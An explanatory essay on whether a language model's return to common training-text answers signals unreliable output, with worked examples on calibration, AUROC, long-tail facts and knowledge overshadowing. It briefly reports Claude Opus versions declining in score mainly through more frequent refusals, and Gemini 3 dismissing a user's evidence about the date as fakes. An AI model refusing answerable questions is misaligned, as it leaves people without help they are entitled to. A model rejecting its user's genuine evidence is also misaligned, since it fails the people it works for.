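# Reversion to training priors as a signal of unreliable model output

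## The question and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. After some further training, it can answer questions and carry out instructions. The model tends toward answers that are common in its training text, and it sometimes gives one even when the prompt asks for or supports a different answer. A user who notices this might suspect that the training text held little about the subject, that the model fell back on what is usual, and that its other answers in that area may be unreliable too. This test is attractive because anyone could run it in a chat window. Whether it works depends on why models return to common answers, and there is more than one reason.

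A model told to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" will often answer "Paris" anyway. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,500 such prompts. Each prompt naturally calls for one particular word, such as the end of an idiom or the colour of the sky at noon. Rana first measured the word's probability without any prohibition, then forbade the word by name and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its initial probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. On these high-probability prompts, the prohibition reduced the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when it worked, and still reduced it by 0.19 when it failed.

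### From training text to a prior

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text that actually comes next more probable. This also puts facts into the weights, since a model that reliably completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" has in effect stored that fact. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge, as opposed to contextual knowledge, which the prompt supplies.

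How well a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in training text at controlled rates, including one about a company named Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. The models scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about facts that never appeared in training. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further mention added less than the one before. Earlier work reviewed in *Facts in Stats* (2025) tracked the probabilities of planted facts during training and found that they build up through many small updates. These updates fade unless the text repeats the fact, so a model may retain almost nothing of a fact that appears only twice.

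In statistics, a prior is the probability one assigns before looking at the evidence. For a language model, the evidence is the prompt, and the training prior is how likely training makes each output before the prompt is taken into account. This prior can affect the model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the task. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, a model now long superseded, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

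Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move a prior, and in simple cases the arithmetic is short. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the shops in a certain town close on Sundays. Experience of other towns suggests 0.8, and this person trusts that experience as much as 20 observations in the town itself. That amounts to starting with 16 imaginary closed shops and 4 open ones. The usual way to write such a prior is a Beta distribution with α = 16 and β = 4, and the updating rule, which Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, apply to coins, simply adds the real observations to the imaginary ones. After n shops, of which k are closed, the estimate is

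(α + k) / (α + β + n).

After two visits, both to open shops, the estimated probability that the next shop is closed is 16/22, or 0.73, so the best guess is still "closed". After two hundred open shops, it is 16/220, or 0.07. With little evidence the estimate is mostly prior, which is rational because most towns where the first two shops happen to be open are ordinary towns. In the unusual town, though, the guess is wrong until enough observations come in. The same intuition is behind treating a return to the common answer as a sign of sparse data, with an obscure subject in place of the town and mentions in the training text in place of the visits.

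The formula is a fair guide to the direction in which evidence moves actual models, but a poor guide to how far it moves them. Gupta and colleagues told several open models that a coin landed heads some stated percentage of the time. Base models, meaning models without instruction tuning, still gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever the prompt stated. Showing them a run of flips worked much better. Three flips helped noticeably, although a hundred did not quite bring the models to the true bias. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters one flip at a time and compared their estimates with the exact Bayesian answer. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to the middle, while the larger models' frequently overshot toward 0 or 1.

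### Default answers, reversion and resistance

The default answer is the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes against it. Reversion means giving the default answer although the prompt asks for or supports a different one. Resistance measures how often that happens. Write q for the question, d for its default answer and c for the instruction or evidence that opposes the default. Then

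resistance = P(d | q, c),

the probability of the default answer given the question and the opposition to it. To estimate it, one runs the same prompt many times and counts. A model that answers "Paris" in 7 of 16 trials after the prohibition has a resistance of about 0.44.

Resistance depends on both the question and the opposing input. In the coin experiments, a sentence stating the bias and a string of flips displaying it had very different effects on the same models. Resistance also needs to be interpreted alongside P(d | q), the probability of the same answer without opposition. Rana's 5% comes from prompts where the expected word started with a probability below 0.2, so that word was hardly a default.

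Evidence can oppose a default as well as an instruction can. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five models that accept images a set of altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, and asked them to count. Their "bias rate", the share of answers that match the expected biased one, is resistance under another name, and it came to 75.7%. (One of their seven picture types is a grid with a single odd cell, where the pull comes from the rest of the picture and owes little to training.)

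### Measuring whether a warning works

Reversion is supposed to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with more data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned mostly from English and has to work in a language with few written resources, where more text in that language would reduce the uncertainty. Reversion is not supposed to detect aleatoric uncertainty, such as doubt about which of two meanings a writer intended by an ambiguous phrase, which no amount of text would settle.

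There are two common standards for judging a warning signal, and people often confuse them. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the disagreement. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

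A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are useless for catching errors. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, its ECE is zero, but a user can't tell from the scores which answers are wrong.

For that purpose the better measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins. If three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score that carries no information gets 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order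 of the scores. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, it does not change if a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount, however misleading those confidences become.

Filtering answers with a confidence signal that has a respectable AUROC can still discard many valid ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that existing signals mostly reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a simulation in that paper with an AUROC of 0.71, a user had to discard 52% of the valid answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%.

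Resistance can go through the same test with its sign reversed. If high resistance marks unreliable answers, then 1 − resistance should rank correct answers above wrong ones clearly more than half the time. ECE applies only after someone converts resistance into a probability of being right, because a resistance of 0.44 does not by itself correspond to any particular accuracy.

### The argument and its gap

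The case for using reversion as a warning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models revert to default answers where training data are scarce.
2. Where training data are scarce, models are less accurate.
3. Reversion can be observed, as resistance.
4. Therefore resistance indicates lower accuracy.

"Accuracy" has to mean accuracy on the plain question, without the opposing instruction or evidence. Otherwise the conclusion is nearly true by definition, since a model that reverts has missed what the prompt called for. For example, the five models showed very high resistance when counting what the altered pictures showed, averaging 17.05%, but they identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered versions of familiar subjects.

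Even with accuracy defined, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. If the premises are true, scarce training data lead to resistance, but the conclusion requires inferring scarcity from resistance. That inference is safe only if little else produces resistance. Suppose, for illustration, that a model faces 1,000 questions. Training data are scarce for 200 of them, and on these the model is 40% accurate and reverts 60% of the time under some standard challenge. Data are plentiful for the other 800, where the model is 90% accurate. Suppose also that, within each group, reverting is unrelated to being right. How strongly reversion indicates a wrong answer then depends on how often the model reverts on the 800 questions with plentiful data.

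| Reversion on well-documented questions | Accuracy where the model reverts | Accuracy where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 85% |
| 40% | 76% | 83% |
| 75% | 82% | 76% |

All three premises hold in every row, but resistance is a good warning only in the top row. It is a weak warning in the middle row and misleading in the bottom row, where a user who distrusted the resistant answers would discard the better ones.

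The bottom row is also plausible. The Bayesian picture that supports the first premise predicts it for some kinds of challenge. In the earlier example, the estimate that a shop is closed is 0.73 in the town with two observations, so the default answer is "closed". In the town with two hundred, it is 0.07, and the default is "open". Suppose a prompt supplies contrary evidence worth 20 observations in each case. The first estimate falls to 16/42, or 0.38, and the default changes to "open". The second rises only to 36/240, or 0.15, and the default stays the same. Plentiful data therefore make a default harder to change, even though they also make it less likely that the default is merely the general pattern. Rana's results lend this some support, since violations rose with the strength of the model's original expectation. Rana measured the model's probabilities and did not count training examples,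 so we have to infer that a strong expectation reflects abundant data, though that is easy to infer for the capital of France.

Reversion has several causes that need to be separated. A model may default to the general pattern because it lacks data. In substitution, it gives a common answer in place of the right answer to a question about a rarer case. In retention, it keeps a stored fact when a text in the prompt contradicts it. In pattern-following, it uses a familiar way of solving a problem despite an instruction it can understand. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) attributes this habit to training data that tie a solution method too tightly to a type of problem. Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into a chat assistant, can itself produce a stance to which the model keeps returning. Defaults for lack of data support the argument that reversion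 signals unreliable output, and so does substitution to the extent that the rarer case is thinly documented. The other kinds can appear on subjects where the model has plenty of data.

The cause of a real episode can be hard to identify. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, the model would not accept that the year was 2025. In Karpathy's account, reproduced in *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, he offered articles and images as proof and the model dismissed them as fakes. Scarcity is the obvious explanation, since a model's training text stops some time before its release and may contain little or nothing about the present. Alice Blair, who met the same behaviour while editing a newsletter, instead suspected that too much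 reinforcement learning on evaluations during post-training might have left the model expecting any given prompt to be a test. Karpathy's dispute ended when he switched on the search tool, which fits the scarcity explanation, but another user reported that Gemini doubted even web search results, which fits Blair's.

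## What scarce training data does to answers

The case for treating reversion as a warning starts from the claims that models revert to default answers where training data are scarce and that they are less accurate there. The clearest support for the first claim comes from networks much simpler than chatbots. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one collection of examples and then tested them on inputs that resembled it less and less. The predictions tended to drift toward a single constant, usually close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. The common expectation had been that predictions on unfamiliar inputs would be erratic and overconfident.

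### The best prediction without looking

The name for this constant is the optimal constant solution. During training, a loss function L measures how badly a prediction f misses the correct label y. With N training examples, the optimal constant solution is the one prediction that gives the lowest average loss when the network has to use it for every example:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)].

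The inputs do not appear in the formula, only the labels.

Take a network that sorts pictures into three classes, where 70% of the training pictures belong to class A, 20% to B and 10% to C. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. (Language models train on the same loss, with the next piece of text as the class.) If the network gives every picture the same probabilities a, b and c, its average loss is

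−(0.7 ln a + 0.2 ln b + 0.1 ln c).

The three probabilities a, b and c must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, no such change reduces the loss, which requires 0.7/a = 0.2/b = 0.1/c. The only probabilities that satisfy this are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the shares of the classes. The loss is then 0.80. Equal probabilities would give 1.10, and more extreme probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would give 0.97.

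A network that has drifted all the way to this constant picks A for every picture, with 70% confidence, and gets every B and C wrong. Like the guess about Sunday closing in a town nobody has visited, its answer isn't based on anything specific to the case.

The constant depends on the loss. With squared error, it is the average label. With a loss that scores both an estimate and its margin of uncertainty, it is the average with a wide margin. The second case helped rule out the simpler explanation that strange inputs make all of a network's outputs smaller, because the predicted margin grew instead of shrinking.

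Kang and colleagues found the drift on eight datasets. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. They also trained on product photographs of furniture and tested on clip art, and trained on sharp faces and tested on blurred ones. In other tests, the animals and objects were of different subtypes from those in the training data, or the skin images came from different countries. To measure how unfamiliar the test inputs were, they trained a small separate classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the constant.

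The evidence from images is much better than the evidence from language. Only one of the eight datasets was text, a set of Amazon reviews. Its test reviews came from users who did not appear in training, and to make the difference larger, the researchers kept only the test reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less sure of the examples they get wrong, even familiar ones, so this selection alone would move predictions toward the constant.

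### Why the drift happens, and when it does not

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed set of numbers, called biases. Training shapes the matrices around the patterns in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those patterns, so its signal gets weaker from layer to layer, while the biases stay the same. By the last layers, the output comes mostly from the biases. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. They also proved a version of this for a simplified class of networks.

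The researchers report two cases where the drift toward a constant prediction failed. In the first, they altered images of handwritten digits to fool the network. These images were easy to tell from the training images but produced stronger internal signals than normal digits and predictions further from the constant. In the second, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the average, but adding specks of noise raised them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

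Both failures suggest that predictions drift toward the default only when an unfamiliar input lacks the features the network learned to use. An input that contains a misleading feature can produce a confident prediction far from the default. Similarly, an obscure question that resembles a well-known one could lead a language model to a confident wrong answer, and checking for a return to the default would miss the error.

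### How fine-tuning sets the default

The constant answer a network reverts to can also be an abstention. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards: +1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. Naming the same class every time would have earned an average of −3.5 on the training data, so the best choice without seeing the image was to abstain. As the images became noisier, this network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because no training image had "abstain" as its correct label.

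A language model can also take a default from its post-training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, a small open model, during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Some of these examples concern things the model already learned from its large training corpus. For the others, the model has no stored fact that would help it predict the given answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. They hypothesized that the model falls back on this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

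The researchers measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model answered it before fine-tuning. They then varied only the labels. In a multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to familiar examples were spread evenly over the letters A to D for both models. The correct answers to unfamiliar examples were also spread evenly for the first model, but were half B and half C for the second. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

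They repeated this with short open questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and three ways of labelling:

- When every example had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as their answer, the model increasingly replied "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions.
- When the same number of "I don't know" labels fell on examples regardless of familiarity, the model said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

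Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of example answers, had the same effect. With four options, a reward of 2 for a right answer and a penalty of 3 for a wrong one, a random guess earns −1.75 on average. On questions it could not answer, the model guessed when the penalty for abstaining was 3, since guessing then lost less on average, and abstained when there was no penalty.

Whether a model's default on an unfamiliar subject is a guess or "I don't know" depends on training choices that a user cannot see. If the default is "I don't know", no test for reversion is needed, because that answer is already a warning. But if the model gives that answer whether or not the subject is familiar, it doesn't indicate missing data. The proposed test would be most useful where the default is a guess, but such a default can be hard to recognise. On a multiple-choice question it may be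 a fixed preference for certain letters. On an open question it is a type of response, such as a name of the right kind, and the name can differ each time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example from USTC Hackergame, a Chinese hacking contest. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges, and someone checking for a common answer would not have noticed.

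*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on what networks can compute beyond their training data, makes a similar point. Some networks diverge on unfamiliar inputs instead of settling on a constant. If a simple network learns the curve x² from points between −3 and 3, it may continue past 3 in a straight line with a slope of about 6. One such network gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. A classifier's outputs can't diverge like this because they are probabilities that must add up to 1. Rocha and colleagues regard both behaviours as the same failure to compute the real rule, but consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than a visibly diverging one.

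The fine-tuning results are limited evidence about current chatbots. They come from one small model tuned for one task at a time, and the researchers note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar. The two Kang studies show which default answer a network gives when its training offers little help, but neither tested whether the network keeps that answer when an instruction or a text contradicts it. On the Bayesian picture, a default that rests on little evidence should be easy to override.

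### Accuracy and the number of documents

The second claim, that models are less accurate where training data are scarce, has older and more direct support. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents supported the answer to each of many thousands of questions. The long tail is the many facts that each appear in only a few places. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this across 2.1 terabytes of text. Of 300 documents checked by hand, about 60% contained at least some of the information needed to answer the question.

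They then measured closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with no supporting text in the prompt. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Accuracy depended on how often documents mentioned the subject and the answer together. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. Some facts about a famous person can therefore be poorly documented, and a user who judges an answer's reliability by the person's fame will overlook this.

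Models struggled with questions about rare facts because of what they had stored, not because the questions were harder. People who answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rare facts, and so did models given the right paragraph.

The researchers also tested the causal link by retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus, but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model could seldom answer anyway. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, which may explain a little of the fall.

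Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with an easier method in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions, by putting facts from the database Wikidata into templates for 16 types of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how much the web discusses each subject. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects.

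PopQA also shows that models can answer correctly even when training data are scarce. They accurately answered questions about which country something is in at every level of popularity, probably because names contain clues. For relationships with few possible answers, the models often reverted to the dominant one, such as "red" when asked for a colour, which is correct whenever the thing is red. How strongly rarity predicts error depends on how often the default is correct for that type of question, and this varies a lot between questions about countries and questions about film directors.

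### Head and tail facts in OLMo 2

Both of these studies are old by the standards of the field, and page views are only a proxy for how often a subject appears in training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched for each subject in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of open models with a public training corpus. It tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions about "head" subjects, the most frequent ones, and "tail" subjects, which occur exactly once in the corpus. Each model answered every question 11 times.

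They also trained classifiers on the models' hidden states, the numbers that pass between layers while a model processes text. One of these classifiers scores all four options and picks the highest, so its accuracy can be compared directly with the accuracy of the model's own answers. Guessing would give 25% in every column.

| Model size (parameters) | Head: model's answers | Head: classifier | Tail: model's answers | Tail: classifier |
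|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 87% | 91% | 54% | 76% |
| 13 billion | 88% | 91% | 61% | 77% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 93% | 68% | 79% |

The paper's main conclusion is that models often store rare facts but fail to express them, and that this gap narrows as models grow. The table's comparison of 76% with 54% is a fairer measure of the gap than the summary's comparison of 84% with 54%, because the summary's two figures measure different things. The 54% is the smallest model's accuracy on tail questions. The 84% is the average score that a simpler classifier gave to correct answers to the same questions. Because that classifier scores one answer at a time, an uninformative score would be about 50%.

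Even that gap may not come entirely from stored facts. Ye and colleagues ran the same classifiers on questions about events after March 2025, when OLMo 2 had already come out. In the version of this test that kept all questions, the simpler classifier scored 81% on current events with the smallest model, nearly as high as on tail facts. The four-option classifier got 67% right, while the model itself got 48%. The model cannot have stored these events, but it may have had older knowledge that made some options more likely, or the classifiers may have picked up hints in the wording. Either could also have raised the scores on tail facts.

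The consistency of the answers matters more for reversion. The smallest model gave its most frequent answer in an average of 93% of trials on head questions and 74% on tail questions. For the largest model, the figures were 97% and 82%. Both models were therefore less consistent where training data was scarce. This does not directly measure resistance, since nothing in the prompt opposed the answers, but it fits poorly with the idea that a model's answers are hardest to change where it has seen the least data.

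### Self-checking on unseen events

Ye and colleagues also had each model judge whether its own answers were correct. They report that when the largest model first wrote out its reasoning, its judgements were right 83% of the time on content from its training text and 49% of the time, no better than chance, on content it had never seen. If the finding holds, a model is least able to check its own answers on unfamiliar content, where a user most needs a warning. An outside signal such as reversion would then be more valuable.

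There are two reasons to doubt it. First, the main set of unseen questions was not a fair sample. To exclude anything the models might already know, the researchers asked all three models each question 11 times in open-ended form and kept only the questions that every model got wrong every time. This filter widens the gap between seen and unseen content. Without it, the largest model's accuracy on current events rises from 44% to 61%, and the gap to seen web questions shrinks from 36 points to 20. On the other unseen set, a news quiz called RealTime QA, the filter made little difference to that model's accuracy.

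Second, the score for self-checking depends heavily on how many answers are right. A model that approves all of its answers scores the percentage that are right. In the setting behind the headline figures, the largest model's answers were right 82% and 46% of the time, so approving everything would have scored almost the same as the 83% and 49% that the paper reports. The proper comparison is with whichever constant verdict scores higher, "correct" every time or "incorrect" every time. The next table shows this comparison for the largest model, this time without written reasoning.

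| Questions | Model's answers right | Self-check right | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, in training text | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| Web, in training text | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| RealTime QA, filtered | 44% | 55% | 56% |
| Current events, filtered | 44% | 53% | 56% |
| RealTime QA, unfiltered | 42% | 67% | 58% |
| Current events, unfiltered | 61% | 64% | 61% |

On familiar content, the self-check does barely better than marking every answer correct. Its largest gains over giving every answer the same verdict, 9 and 4 points, are on the unfiltered questions about later events. The paper acknowledges that it did not account for the balance between right and wrong answers. Its data show that OLMo 2 is much less accurate on events it never saw, but give little reason to think that the model's ability to judge its own answers collapses there.

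### How far larger models have closed the gap

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as it had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. In 2026 the gap is much narrower for moderately rare facts. But in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found that models persistently fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge despite better average performance.

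Li's measurement, the broadest, covers 201 models and about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research field of a computer scientist whose papers have 10 to 50 citations. Among open models, ten times as many parameters added about 16 points of accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, with a monthly gain statistically indistinguishable from zero between September 2023 and June 2026. On reasoning tests, however, small models have been quickly catching up with older large ones. Li's explanation is that models can compress a reasoning skill but have to store individual facts, such as the founding year of a particular museum.

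Increasing model size helps most in the middle of the range. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 30 points in the fourth tier but only about 2 in the rarest. This may reconcile the earlier studies. PopQA's least popular questions were perhaps about facts so rare that no 2022 model was large enough to begin improving on them, and a straight line fitted to such early progress would overestimate how much larger models needed to be.

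The best models now get about 22–28% of the rarest tier right, and the typical model about 8%, partly by lucky guessing. The tier is hard partly by definition, because it consists of questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of Li's six reference models, could not answer. Sorting questions this way will always leave a bottom tier that looks nearly impossible, however much models learn. The next tier up shows more about how leading models differ, since GPT-5.5 got 67% of it right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 20%.

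*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) differs on what limits the largest models. It finds that they encode nearly all the facts it tested, including rare ones, but have trouble recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro stored slightly fewer of the rare facts than the popular ones but recalled far fewer of them, while small models often lacked the rare facts altogether. Li's results are consistent with both explanations. Reasoning before answering cannot add a fact to a model's weights, but it can help the model recall one it has stored. In Li's comparison of 30 models with and without such reasoning, the benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and vanished in the rarest tier. This would be expected if models have stored the moderately obscure facts but often fail to recall them, and have never stored most of the rarest.

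Some of the measured failures also reflect changes in a model's default behavior. Li scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. By that measure, Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. Li doubts that the later models know less and attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals.

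## When a common answer replaces a rare one

In substitution, a model is asked about a rare case but gives the answer to a related common case that most of the question's wording also fits. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The decisive detail is the part of the prompt that makes the common answer wrong. In this example it is the word "singer", without which Kim would be a reasonable answer.

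Substitution depends on the ratio of common to rare training examples, as well as on the number of rare ones. A model that ignores the detail separating the two cases can at best give each answer a probability equal to its share of the training examples with the same wording. With five common examples for every rare one, the common answer gets a probability of 5/6, or 0.83. With a hundred for every rare one, it gets 0.99. Five hundred common examples and a hundred rare ones also give 0.83, although a hundred examples may be plenty to learn a fact from.

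Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind in OLMo 7B, a predecessor of the OLMo 2 models. When they asked it for outstanding black scientists, its list included two white men, an Asian physicist and an actress. When they asked for female AI scientists, the list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By their count, the training text mentioned the requested group about 15,000 times in the first case and never in the second, compared with 121,000 and 431 mentions of the more common group. These examples are hand-picked. The two errors look alike to a user, but only the second involves a subject missing from the training text.

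### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Nobody can count every way of phrasing a fact on the web, so Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the ratio on artificial text. They trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. Each set contained a group of common statements with one answer and a single rare statement with another answer, and all of them shared part of their wording. The researchers then varied three quantities, one at a time:

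- Relative popularity, P, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. It ran from 2 to 100.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the decisive detail. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, one of which is "singer", so L is 7.
- Model size, S, is the number of parameters. It ran from 160 million to 13 billion.

Their error measure, R, is a ratio of two rates:

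R = (share of rare questions that get the common answer) / (share of common questions that get the common answer).

If a model gives the common answer to 45% of the rare questions and 90% of the common ones, R is 0.5. The division allows for models that have not fully learned the common fact. R rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

R = α log(P/P₀)

R = β log(L/L₀)

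R = γ log(S/S₀)

The slopes α, β and γ come from fitting the results, as do P₀, L₀ and S₀, the values at which each line reaches zero. Because of the logarithm, going from 2 common statements to 20 adds as much to R as going from 5 to 50. The lines can only describe a limited range, since a small enough ratio would give a negative error rate and a large enough one would give an impossibly high rate. Each line also assumes that the other two quantities stay constant, so the law does not give the combined effect of, say, a high ratio and a long prompt.

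Every set had one rare statement, so the number of rare examples stayed the same while the errors grew with the ratio. The researchers did not run the opposite test, keeping the ratio constant and adding examples of both kinds. The document counts of Kandpal and colleagues suggest that more rare examples may well help even at a constant ratio.

To test whether the law could predict errors, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, the questions asked where events took place, and the answer was "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for one. Other sets covered dates, gender, negation, arithmetic and logic. The lines from the random-token experiments predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. If the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be off by 4 percentage points. The law therefore predicted errors well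 for small training sets with known ratios, but predicting the errors of a released chatbot would require the ratios in its original training text, and the researchers call measuring those an open problem.

For released models they offer individual cases. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box would be alive when someone opened it. When the prompt instead listed the contents of the box at greater length, with a dead cat as the first item, the model answered 50%, as in the famous version of the puzzle. The decisive detail was still there, but it was a smaller part of the prompt. (The researchers also built an error detector on this idea, which removes words from a prompt to find those with too little effect on the answer.)

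### Why larger models can do worse

The growth of R with model size seems to conflict with the finding that larger models answer more questions about rare facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this growth to compression. In their view, larger models are better at finding patterns that cover many examples, and a strong pattern can override an exception. They did not test this explanation by examining the models' internals. Most of the larger models also came from different families, so size was not the only difference.

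Both findings can be true, because the artificial experiment probably didn't test the main advantage of larger models, which is room to store more facts. Its training sets were so small that even the smallest model may have had room for every statement. Extra parameters could then do little except strengthen the tendency to generalise.

On real questions, storage seems to matter more. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave models multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more popular than the right one. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 37% at 0.5 billion parameters to 58% at 32 billion. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but with substitution causing a larger share of them. If so, reversion would become a weaker sign of missing data as models grow.

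### Wrong answers about films, songs and birthplaces

If substitution is common in ordinary question answering, wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 26,000 questions in three datasets. Movies asks who directed a film, Songs asks who performed a song, and Basketball asks which city a player was born in. The six models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper measured popularity by counting the Wikipedia pages in different languages that Wikidata lists for a person or city. It also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the question's subject and the answer.

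In their summary, roughly 40–70% of wrong answers are more popular than the right one, although their full results reach 79%. If a model picked a wrong director at random from the right answers to other questions, the pick would be more popular than the right director about half the time. For the five models other than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 48–64% for films and 44–60% for songs, which is not far from chance. For birthplaces it was 69–79%, a clear lean toward well-known cities.

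The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same contrast. The popularity figures in this table cover only the questions it got wrong.

| | Movies | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the model's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Different names as a share of wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

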